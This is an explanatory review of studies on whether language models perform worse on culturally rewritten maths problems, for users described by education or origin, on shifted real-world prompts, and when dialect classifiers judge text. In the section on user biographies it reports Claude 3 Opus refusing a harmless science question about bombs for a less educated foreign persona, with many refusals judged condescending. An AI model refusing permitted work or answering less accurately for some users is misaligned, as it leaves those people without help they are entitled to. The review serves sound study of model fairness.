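| Model | Original score | Smallest fall | Largest fall | Significant falls, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 0.3 (Haiti) | 1.1 (Pakistan) | 0 |
| Mistral Saba | 87 | 0.3 (Pakistan) | 1.3 (Moldova) | 0 |
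| GPT-4o | 93 | 0.7 (Haiti) | 2.0 (Pakistan) | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 1.8 (Haiti) | 2.9 (Pakistan) | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92 | 1.2 (Haiti) | 3.0 (Solomon Islands) | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 1.7 (Moldova) | 4.6 (Somalia) | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 2.5 (Haiti, Solomon Islands) | 3.8 (Moldova) | 6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77 | 1.7 (Pakistan) | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 3.5 (Solomon Islands) | 5.9 (Somalia) | 6 |

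Every model scored lower on every version, by 2.2 points on average. Of the 84 drops, 51 were significant at the 5% level by McNemar's test, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba had the smallest drops, none of them significant.

The scoring rule makes the drops in accuracy larger than those a user would notice. If a model answers correctly 98% of the time, three independent answers will all be right about 94% of the time. At 97%, that falls to about 91%. A 1-point drop in single-answer accuracy can therefore appear as a drop of nearly 3 points.

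### Versions for five regions

In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) made Indian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and African versions of all 1,319 questions. The African version draws on Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. Gemini 1.5 Flash put in placeholders, GPT-4o mini suggested replacements, and a program inserted them. The three annotators who then checked the questions were all computer science students of Indian origin, so they could confirm that the numbers were intact but may have missed odd details in the Korean or African versions.

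The team tested six open models with five prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained one worked example and no instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Indian | African | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.0 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
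| Gemma 2 9B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 91.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.1 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 91.4 |

Scores fell in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and the average change across all 30 was a drop of about 2.5 points. Tomar and colleagues report that, by McNemar's test, many of the smaller Llama's drops were significant. The larger Llama's scores differed significantly from the original with three of the five prompts, including this one.

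Some results with the other prompts look like technical failures. The models had to put their answer after a row of hash signs. Gemma 2 scored 9% on the original questions without a worked example but 75% with one. It could evidently solve the problems, so the 9% mostly measures whether it followed the format.

The largest average fall, 13 points for the smaller Llama on the African version, also depends on one unusually low score. With one prompt, the model scored 33% on that version and 73% to 74% on the other four. Without that prompt, the average fall is 5 points.

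Tomar and colleagues name Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral as the most resilient models, but the evidence for Gemma 3 is weak. Its average scores on the African, Japanese and Chinese versions were slightly higher than on the original questions, but only because its score on the originals dropped from 94% to about 85% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Something probably went wrong in those runs. On the Indian version, Gemma 3 lost 11 points on average, the second-largest fall in the study. Mixtral's average losses were between 0.6 and 2.7 points.

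According to the paper's summary, models with reasoning capabilities handle these changes better. But all six models tested were ordinary chatbots, not reasoning models. The team's only test of reasoning was whether step-by-step prompts helped, and they did for some models.

### Did regional training help Mistral Saba?

Mistral trained Saba on text from the Middle East and South Asia. Karim and colleagues credit this training for Saba's results on the Pakistani questions and conclude that cultural familiarity can improve mathematical performance.

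But Saba's score did not improve. It got 48 questions wrong that it had answered correctly in the original, and 45 right that it had previously got wrong, a net loss of three. On the Haitian version, where its regional training should not have helped, the net loss was four. Saba was stable on all six versions, which suggests a general cause. For example, it may have memorised fewer of the original questions than other models had, so changing them would have lowered its score less.

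One comparison does fit the regional explanation. Mistral Large, from the same company, lost 3.9 points more than Saba on the Pakistani version and 3.4 more on the Somali version, but only 0.3 more on the Moldovan version. However, the two models differ in many ways besides regional data. A fair test would compare one model's scores before and after training on South Asian text.

The other study found a similar pattern. With three of the five prompts, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost less on the Chinese version than on any other. But Google's Gemma 3 also did better on the Chinese version than on the other four with four of the five prompts, so Qwen's result may be due to easier questions rather than its Chinese training data.

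### Currencies and faulty rewrites

GPT-4o solved the swimming pool problem in dollars, but when the price was written as "HTG .1", it took the price as 1 gourde and answered 120. Karim and colleagues suggest that models tend to treat amounts in gourdes as whole numbers because people rarely use fractions of a gourde. The punctuation may also matter, because the decimal point directly follows the dollar sign in the original but comes after a space in the rewrite, where it is easier to miss.

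The program that filled the placeholders also left stray spaces elsewhere. In one question in the Surinamese version, there are ". 75 gift bags" per guest because "1 / 4" of the guests don't come. Adding the same spaces to the dollar version would show how much of the fall they cause.

Some rewrites also change the situation. In one original problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip with plane tickets at $5,000 each, and the answer key assumes two tickets. In the Pakistani version, Khalid gives the trip to his "jija", or brother-in-law, and models counted only one ticket. The team attributes this to difficulty with non-Western families, but a man may well send his brother-in-law on holiday without going along. Testing an American version with "brother-in-law" would help show whether the unfamiliar term or the changed situation caused the different answer. Some rewrites also mismatch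 names and pronouns. In one, Amy becomes Gheorghe, a man's name, but is still called "she".

The error counts suggest that currencies and family terms matter more than they first seem to. Karim and colleagues had a language model sort 18,887 errors by type and found that only 8.5% involved currencies or relationships. That is a share of all errors, including those on problems that were hard in every version. Across all the models, the cultural versions had on average 443 more errors than the original questions, and these extra errors divide as follows.

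| Type of error | Original | Average cultural version | Share of the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | 30% |
| Currency or unit | 0 | 124 | 28% |
| Relationships | 65 | 131 | 15% |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | 11% |
| Calculation | 890 | 938 | 11% |
| Other | 0 | 24 | 5% |

By this count, currencies and relationships account for about 43% of the extra errors. The figure is rough because the model that sorted the errors may have attributed them to the currency more readily when it was unfamiliar, and the researchers checked only 50 cases. One row of the data also looks wrong, because Llama 3.1 70B has almost the same number of errors as the 8B model (3,276 and 3,272) although its accuracy was far higher.

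### Longer and rarer words

Foreign names often take more tokens. In an example from Karim and colleagues, changing three names to Moldovan ones lengthened a question from 104 tokens to 109. They did not test whether models made more errors on questions that grew more, and they do not claim that the extra tokens cause errors. Yang's experiments with African American English give some reason to doubt that they do, since making models read one character at a time did not close the dialect gap.

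Personal names may not be the main problem. Details about people appear in 90.7% of the questions and 89.2% of the errors, while details about money appear in 35.2% of the questions and 44.8% of the errors. But questions about money could be harder in any culture, and nearly every question contains names, so there are few questions without them for comparison.

### Changing the names without changing the culture

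Any new name might lower a score, whether or not it is foreign. Mixtral correctly calculated how long Jim spends watching television and reading over four weeks. When Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken replaced Jim, it failed to account for the routine happening three times a week. A researcher would also have to replace Jim with another English name, such as Bob, to learn whether culture contributed to the error.

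Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made this kind of change by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary. They also set conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave them to 25 models. To check the templates, they read ten versions of each by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

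Changing only the names, which here include foods, places and currencies, left scores close to those on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them most. Familiar replacements therefore seem to lower scores only slightly, which supports the idea that unfamiliar ones cause some of the loss in the cultural versions. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and questions differ. Neither cultural study tested familiar replacement names, which would have been the best control.

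For 21 of the 25 models in GSM-Symbolic, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions, as one would expect if some models had seen the originals in training. But the names-only and cultural versions both keep the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could often still use it. Memorisation therefore explains the fall when numbers change better than the fall when only cultural details do, unless the cultural versions replace so many words that the model no longer recognises the question.

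Variation in a model's scores between tests shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that particular names cause its mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each question, whatever the names and numbers, would show a gap of about 18 points by chance across 50 tests of 100 questions.

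Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered accuracy far more than replacing existing details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190. On questions with such additions, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. A cultural rewrite that adds details instead of only replacing words could cause the same kind of error.

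Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, tested seven models from 2024 on the GSM-Symbolic templates. On randomly chosen versions, accuracy was 9.7% below the GSM8K score for Llama 3.2 3B and 2.2% below it for Qwen 2.5 72B. The team then used a program to search for difficult versions by changing one name or number at a time and keeping the versions for which a model's answer looked least like its correct answers to the same template. On the versions this search explored, the two models' accuracy was 17.6% and 9.0% below their GSM8K scores. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a fall of 2.3%.

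Some of that extra difficulty comes from harder numbers, but an average over random replacements can still miss combinations that a model handles badly. Both cultural studies used only one set of replacements per country, so different Pakistani names and foods might have produced a larger or smaller drop.

### What models change when they adapt a problem

Tomar and colleagues used a language model to choose the replacements. To see how models make such replacements, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate and adapt 60 GSM8K problems in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*. The Indian versions were in Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi, the Pakistani ones in Urdu and Sindhi, and the Italian ones in standard Italian and Sicilian.

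The audit tracked 6,489 details from the English originals into the 1,260 translations. For each one, an annotator recorded whether the model had kept it, replaced it with a local equivalent, made it more general, turned it into another kind of thing or left it out. A second annotator coded 15% of the cases and agreed on 91% of them. The audit gives no overall error rate because the labels don't mark whether a change was an error.

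It does give rates for some specific patterns:

- **Disagreement between models.** All three made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but chose the same wording in only 33.5%.
- **Loss of variety.** Every combination of model and language used a narrower range of details than the originals. For personal names the average loss was 2.64 bits of entropy, a measure of variety. This is like going from 32 equally common names to about five.
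- **The wrong country.** The prompt specified Bengali-speaking students in India, but 76.2% of the currency terms in Bengali were the taka of Bangladesh. In Hindi, the models always used Indian rupees.
- **Mixed-up customs.** Models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-finding competition for Eid in Urdu and Sindhi, although egg hunts are not an Eid tradition. The audit reports this as a case, without a rate.

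Not all of these faults would spoil a robustness test, because a question about adding taka or counting eggs at Eid can still have a correct answer. But a researcher who used such questions would be measuring performance on a model's depiction of Pakistan or Bengal. The questions also lack variety, so a few names can appear in many of them. If a model has trouble with one of those names, that weakness can affect many results, but McNemar's test treats each question as independent evidence.

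Changing units is more likely to make the answer key wrong. The models in the audit replaced 38.4% of measurement units with local ones, and Suchdev and Lovato have not yet checked whether the maths still works. Tomar and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to adapt units where necessary but leave the values unchanged. The numerical answer stays the same if miles become kilometres throughout a problem, but it changes if the problem converts feet to inches and the model replaces them with metres and centimetres. The annotators would have had to notice that the original answer was no longer correct.

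### Newer models

Neither cultural study tested a model released after early 2025, so they don't show whether today's leading models still have the gap. The closest evidence comes from FLUKE. Across GPT-5 and four other large models, regional names and objects changed 4.0% of the maths results, and casual wording changed the same share.

GSM8K may also be too easy for a retest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 95% of the original questions under the strict scoring rule and lost at most 1.1 points on the rewritten ones. A stronger model would make fewer errors, leaving less to compare. Harder problems would make a gap easier to detect, as long as people from each country checked the rewrites and a second version used familiar replacement names.

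## Does performance change with who the user is?

Performance can change with the user, but the size of the change depends heavily on how researchers represent the user in the test. Some keep the question fixed and tell the model about the person asking it. Any change in the answer must then come from the description, but the person is invented. Others compare groups of users on prompts that real people typed into a chatbot. These groups also ask about different things, so a difference in performance may come from the questions rather than the users.

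### The same question from different people

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user placed before each question. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

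The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. In one, Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing and fixing old cars. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a PhD from Harvard. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, and Alexei comes from a Russian village with "not much school there".

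On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than without a biography. On SciQ, Claude was significantly less accurate for the less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops in accuracy were not significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

The user's country alone mattered less. The biographies of highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China were adapted from the web pages of real PhD students. GPT-4 and Llama did about equally well for all these users, but Claude scored 78.2% on TruthfulQA without a biography, 82.2% for a Chinese man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman.

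The clearest test of combined disadvantages used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
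| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On SciQ, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for less educated American users than for highly educated ones, and it scored no lower for highly educated Iranians than for highly educated Americans. If these effects added up, Claude would score about 92% for less educated Iranians. It scored 69.3%, so the combination lowered its score far more than either trait did alone. GPT-4 shows no such pattern.

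Claude's refusals followed the same pattern. It declined to choose an answer 3.6% of the time when given no biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for highly educated foreigners and 10.9% for less educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for every group. Refusals don't count as correct answers, so they account for part of Claude's loss in accuracy.

Claude often refused to answer questions that it answered correctly when given no user biography. One SciQ question asks which type of bomb releases an especially large share of its energy as heat. Without a biography, Claude correctly chose nuclear bombs. With the biography of the less educated Russian user, it replied that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. The team read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending,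 patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

### What a biography changes besides the trait

These results show that a few sentences about the user can change the answer to a factual question. They don't establish how much worse the answers would be for a real person with little schooling, because the biographies differ in more than the traits they are meant to represent.

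Some of the biographies describe a trait and also imitate it. In one, Jimmy says in dialect that he had little schooling. A model may respond to the statement, the spelling or both. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had language models write most of the biographies and acknowledge that the results are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effects.

The biographies also set a topic. A biology question follows naturally from a neuroscientist's biography, but Alexei's mentions fishing, and Claude refused to answer his question about ovulation partly because it was "not related to the topics you mentioned". This looks like confusion about the purpose of the biography as well as prejudice about the user. The question would be more natural if the biography described a poorly educated man helping his daughter revise for a science exam.

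Llama's results suggest that the wording of a biography can matter more than the trait it describes. With biographies adapted from real PhD students, Llama scored between 89% and 91% on SciQ, slightly better than without a biography. With the table's biography of a highly educated American, it scored 67.4%, worse than with the biography of a less educated American. Comparing each biography with a prompt that has none therefore mixes the effect of the trait with the effect of adding a paragraph. A neutral paragraph of the same length would be a better control.

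In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these influences. They compared users who would plausibly ask a given question with users who had unrelated interests, such as a trainee shipbroker asking where a German biologist studied medicine. They also told the models that wrote the user descriptions to vary personal traits but not the style of English. They tested newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that facts about the user can still make factual answers less reliable.

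### Different signals give different results

People rarely state their race or education before asking a question. A chatbot is more likely to get clues from a name, earlier messages or a dialect. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cues are interchangeable. They gave seven models a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, using two versions each of a name, a direct statement and earlier conversations.

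In one of their examples, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a medical question when the prompt contained no information about the user. It still answered "yes" when the prompt included a man's name, but "no" when the name was a woman's or unisex. When the prompt stated the user's gender with "I am ...", it answered "no" for everyone, and when given earlier conversations, it answered "yes" for everyone. A researcher who tested only names would have reported that the model favours men, while one who tested only conversations would have found no difference.

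Across all the tests, a group's average answers were similar whichever signal the model received, but the differences between groups varied with the signal and tended to be larger for direct statements than for subtler signals. Weeber and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about bias from a single signal, especially one that users seldom give.

Stating who the user is can even have a larger effect than writing in the associated dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B to complete about 2,200 sentences under each of six conditions. When the user said he was a Black man and a sales executive, the model evaded the task 630 times, for instance by asking for the full prompt. It did so 116 times when the instruction was in African American English instead, and 95 times when it was in Standardized English with no self-description. Haq and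 Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but the self-description increased evasions far more than the dialect did. The model also evaded about 850 times in total for users who said they were white or Singaporean.

### Have newer models improved?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025, but it still covers only the three models from 2024. None of the newer studies discussed here repeats the test on the leading models of 2026.

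Related tests suggest that the problem did not disappear with the 2024 models. Some chatbots now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so testing a model with a user's biography is more realistic than it was. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put user profiles into the memory of 15 models and tested their understanding of emotional situations. Scores changed significantly for 11 of them, nearly always for the worse. Answers also changed more often for users who faced economic or social barriers than for wealthy, well-connected users.

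But the same users aren't always at a disadvantage. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which tested predictions of drug side effects, a small medical version of Llama 3 was substantially less accurate for users with postgraduate degrees or private insurance than for users with less education or unstable housing. A developer would have to test each model and task to find out which users get the worst answers.

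### Real prompts from a public chatbot

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, invented no users. Their method, called LENS, uses WildChat, a log of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access in return for letting researchers have the data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt of each English conversation and divided these prompts in three ways:

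- **By time**, into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts.
- **By user group**, according to how early someone started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- **By place**, into nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Each test compares two copies of the same model after fine-tuning. One is fine-tuned on prompts and OpenAI answers from a different part of the log than the test data, for example from Tokyo when the test prompts are from California. The other, which the study calls the oracle, is fine-tuned on data like the test data, in this case from California. Both then answer 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o rates one answer as better or the two as tied.

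The comparison resembles the target drop, because both models are tested on the same prompts. The study included 192 such pairings of training and test data. Fine-tuning three starting models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each of 27 outside training sets produced 81 models.

### How MAUVE compares two sets of prompts

To measure how far the prompts had shifted, Seegmiller and Preum mainly used MAUVE, a score that other researchers designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It works in four steps:

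1. Turn every prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. LENS takes the vectors from the language model itself.
2. Sort the vectors from both sets into clusters.
3. Calculate the share of each set that falls into each cluster. Call these two lists of shares P and Q.
4. Blend P and Q in different proportions and measure how far each one is from the blends.

A blend is R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The distance from P to R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over all clusters i:

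KL(P, R) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Each blend gives one point on a curve, with coordinates e^(−c·KL(Q, R)) and e^(−c·KL(P, R)), where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two sets have the same share in each cluster and close to 0 if they have almost no clusters in common.

Suppose there are only two clusters, stories and code. Of the old prompts, 80% are about stories and 20% about code, while the new ones are 40% stories and 60% code. An equal blend of the two sets is 60% stories and 40% code. The divergence from this blend is 0.092 for the old prompts and 0.081 for the new ones. With the usual c of 5, the area under the whole curve is about 0.74.

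Even two random samples from the same log differ a little. In LENS, such pairs had an average MAUVE of 0.96, which is the baseline for the other scores. MAUVE measures only how much the mix of prompts differs, not what changed or whether the new prompts are harder to answer.

### What the 73% means

The table gives averages over the three starting models. The losses, wins and ties are those of the model that learned from other data, as percentages of the contests. They don't quite add up to 100.

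| Split | Pairings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss", but that figure is the share of contests lost, not a fall in quality. If a judge always gave one model's answers 8.0 out of 10 and the other's 7.9, the second model would lose every contest while being about 1% worse. The study did not measure how much worse the losing answers were.

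The average also combines two very different results. Across time, the older model won about 46% of the contests that had a winner, but across user groups and places, the outside model won only 1% or 2% of them.

The measured shift cannot explain this difference. Prompts were slightly more similar across user groups than across time periods, yet the outside models did far worse across user groups. Prompts were also more similar across user groups by the study's other measures, including one based on shared words and phrases. In the clearest example, prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average across time, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its contests on California prompts. Within each split, though, models tended to lose more often when the shift was larger.

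### Possible reasons for the lopsided results

The study's choice of training data is probably part of the answer. For a test on period 5, the older model might be trained on periods 0 to 2 and the comparison model on periods 0 to 5. Only about a sixth of the comparison model's data then comes from the test period, and about half comes from periods that the older model was also trained on. In the other two splits, all of the comparison model's data comes from the group or place that supplies the test prompts, which gives it a much bigger advantage regardless of the MAUVE score.

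That advantage may include near-copies of the test prompts. Some of the heaviest users repeatedly sent the same template, such as a request for a very short reply to post in a discussion, with a new message inserted each time. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but that would not remove prompts that share a template and differ in content. The opponent could then learn dozens of versions of a prompt and be tested on another.

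A few people may also shape the data for a whole place. Two of the published prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, one of them about a coach losing 45–28. These may reflect one fan's habits more than anything about Pennsylvania. One way to check is to test the opponents on users whose prompts were all kept out of the training data. If the 88% fell sharply, the opponents had mainly learned the habits of individuals.

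The log doesn't identify individuals reliably, though. LENS treats each IP address as a user, but a family or an office can share an address, and one person can have several. Someone whose address changes halfway through the year looks like a new user. An address can also give the wrong location, for example if the person uses a service that hides where they are.

Language is another possible factor. The data are supposed to be in English, but one of the examples from Paris is in French. If many such prompts got through the filter, some of the "geographical" shift is a change of language, and a model trained on prompts from Michigan would have had little French to learn from.

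Differences in the quality of training answers don't explain the results across user groups. WildChat's answers come from several OpenAI models, so their quality may vary. But the study tested every pair of groups in both directions. If one group had better answers, the model trained on them should have beaten some other groups' models when tested on those groups, and this almost never happened. The comparison over time runs in only one direction, so better answers in later periods could explain some of the older models' losses.

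GPT-4o was the only judge, and the study reports no human ratings for these contests. It also reports no second round with the two answers in the opposite order, which would show whether GPT-4o favoured one position. The instructions told GPT-4o to ignore the order, but that doesn't guarantee that it did. Position bias could hardly explain the whole result, because the contests across time were close under the same judging prompt. But a small, consistent difference in format or length could have determined GPT-4o's choice nearly every time.

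The most useful missing control is a head-to-head comparison of two models, each trained on a random sample of the whole log. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples to find the normal MAUVE score but did not give a corresponding figure for wins and losses.

### How prompts changed over time

As the delay grew, the gap between training and test data widened and the older model lost a larger share of contests. To see what had changed, Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts. Early prompts tended to be casual and exploratory, such as a request to make up sentences with the word "impartial". Later ones were often longer, with detailed rules about format. In one, the user told the model to act as a prompt generator for the image program Midjourney and follow a set of guidelines.

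The researchers suggest that users came to expect more as they learned what the models could do. That's plausible, but the people using the service also changed. Following the same addresses from month to month would help separate learning by existing users from the arrival of new ones. The pairs also exaggerate the typical change, because the team chose earlier prompts typical of the training data and later prompts unlike it.

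### Rewriting real prompts

It is possible to combine the two approaches by starting with real prompts and changing only how well the user writes. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did this for Chinese speakers who write to chatbots in English. They took Chinese prompts for writing tasks from WildChat and another log, and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of proficiency. The levels ran from 1 to 4 for each of five aspects of writing:

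- content
- organisation
- vocabulary
- grammar
- mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation

The team gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5. When a prompt was one level higher in an aspect, the reply tended to be rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied a user's spelling or grammar mistakes, but their replies tended to be weaker in content, organisation and vocabulary when the prompt was.

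Content and mechanics had the largest effects on reply quality. But "content" means how relevant and fully developed the ideas are, so a prompt with a low content level may contain less information, and a worse reply to a vaguer request is not necessarily unfair to the user. People who checked 100 translations rated their preservation of the original meaning at 4.13 out of 5, so some detail may have been lost. Among pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

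The learners' English also came from a model imitating learners, and the automatic ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.55). Still, these results are easier to interpret than those from LENS because the researchers know what they changed.

### What logs add, and where the results apply

A log contains prompts that test designers are unlikely to invent, such as one template filled with a hundred different messages, or French in an English dataset. It also records how common each kind of prompt is. A test with invented biographies lacks these unexpected prompts and their frequencies, but it can isolate how a user's description affects the model's answer to a single question. Developers could use logs to find which users and requests their tests have missed, then write matched questions to learn why a model handles them badly.

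LENS tested small models that had learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, all from one place, one user group or one stretch of time. A large general chatbot learns from far more varied material, which probably includes requests like those of every group in the study. LENS therefore doesn't show that people in Moscow get worse answers from ChatGPT than people in California. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not help in LENS, but both models had the same narrow training, so this is little evidence of what broader training would do.

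The results are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its customers' messages and then offers it to new customers. Before doing so, the company could set aside all the messages from some customers, train on the rest and have people rate the model's answers. The ratings would show how much worse the answers are for new customers, which a count of lost contests does not measure.

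## Do the classifiers and reward models that judge text withstand the same shifts?

Many classifiers and reward models score a text differently when only its dialect changes, although the size and even the direction of the change vary. A reward model learns to score a chatbot's answers from people's choices between pairs of replies, and developers use it to train other models. Researchers also use models, such as GPT-4o in LENS, to grade test answers, so a gap between dialects may come from the model that grades the answers rather than the model being tested.

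Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly in both Standardized English and African American English. In Standardized English, the marker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. If the marker accepts only 85% of the right answers in African American English, and still 10% of the wrong ones, measured accuracy there is 0.70. The marker's errors cause the whole 8-point gap.

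A marker's errors can also hide a real gap. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time in the dialect, but the marker accepts 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 78.5%.

### Toxicity classifiers

Early evidence of this problem came from classifiers that websites use to find abusive posts. Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score below 10%. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English, and neither is rude.

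Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used this example and then measured the problem on Twitter. They inferred dialect with an existing model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model linked the words in those tweets to census data on race and ethnicity, and estimated how likely a tweet was to be in African American English or in "white-aligned" English. The estimate is a guess based on vocabulary. Many African Americans don't use the dialect, or use it only in some settings, and some people who use it aren't African American.

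The team trained a classifier on each of two datasets that crowdworkers had labelled. The table shows percentages for new tweets from the same datasets.

| Measure | 25,000 tweets: dialect | 25,000 tweets: white-aligned | 100,000 tweets: dialect | 100,000 tweets: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3 | 87.5 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| Wrongly marked offensive or abusive | 46.3 | 9.0 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
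| Wrongly passed as normal | 1.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 30.5 |

On the smaller dataset, the classifier was more accurate for the dialect, yet it wrongly marked 46.3% of the dialect tweets without an "offensive" label as offensive. Both can be true only if most of the dialect tweets carried that label, so overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The true error rate may also be higher, because the classifier was scored against crowdworkers' labels. If a worker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the result counted as correct.

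Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". This comparison doesn't depend on guessing anyone's dialect, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) made the same kind of comparison with five datasets and simpler classifiers. They used the same dialect model to select users who wrote mostly in one variety. In 9 of 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged African American English significantly more often. A classifier trained on the largest dataset labeled 17.8% of the African American English tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of the white-aligned tweets.

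These are rates of flagging, not of error, because nobody had labelled the tweets. To allow for differences in vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained the same word. Among tweets containing a slur that many African Americans use among themselves in a friendly way, the ratio for "abusive" fell from 2.2 to 1.3, and some other differences reversed. Among tweets containing a common insult, the same classifier classified dialect tweets as hateful 2.7 times as often. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

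### The people who supply the labels

A classifier trained on biased labels tends to reproduce the bias. To test whether labels depend on what annotators know, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race.

When workers saw only the tweet, they judged that African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. That fell to 33.1% when they were also shown the dialect and 30.1% when they were told to think about race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the instruction about race made a significant difference. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the correct ones.

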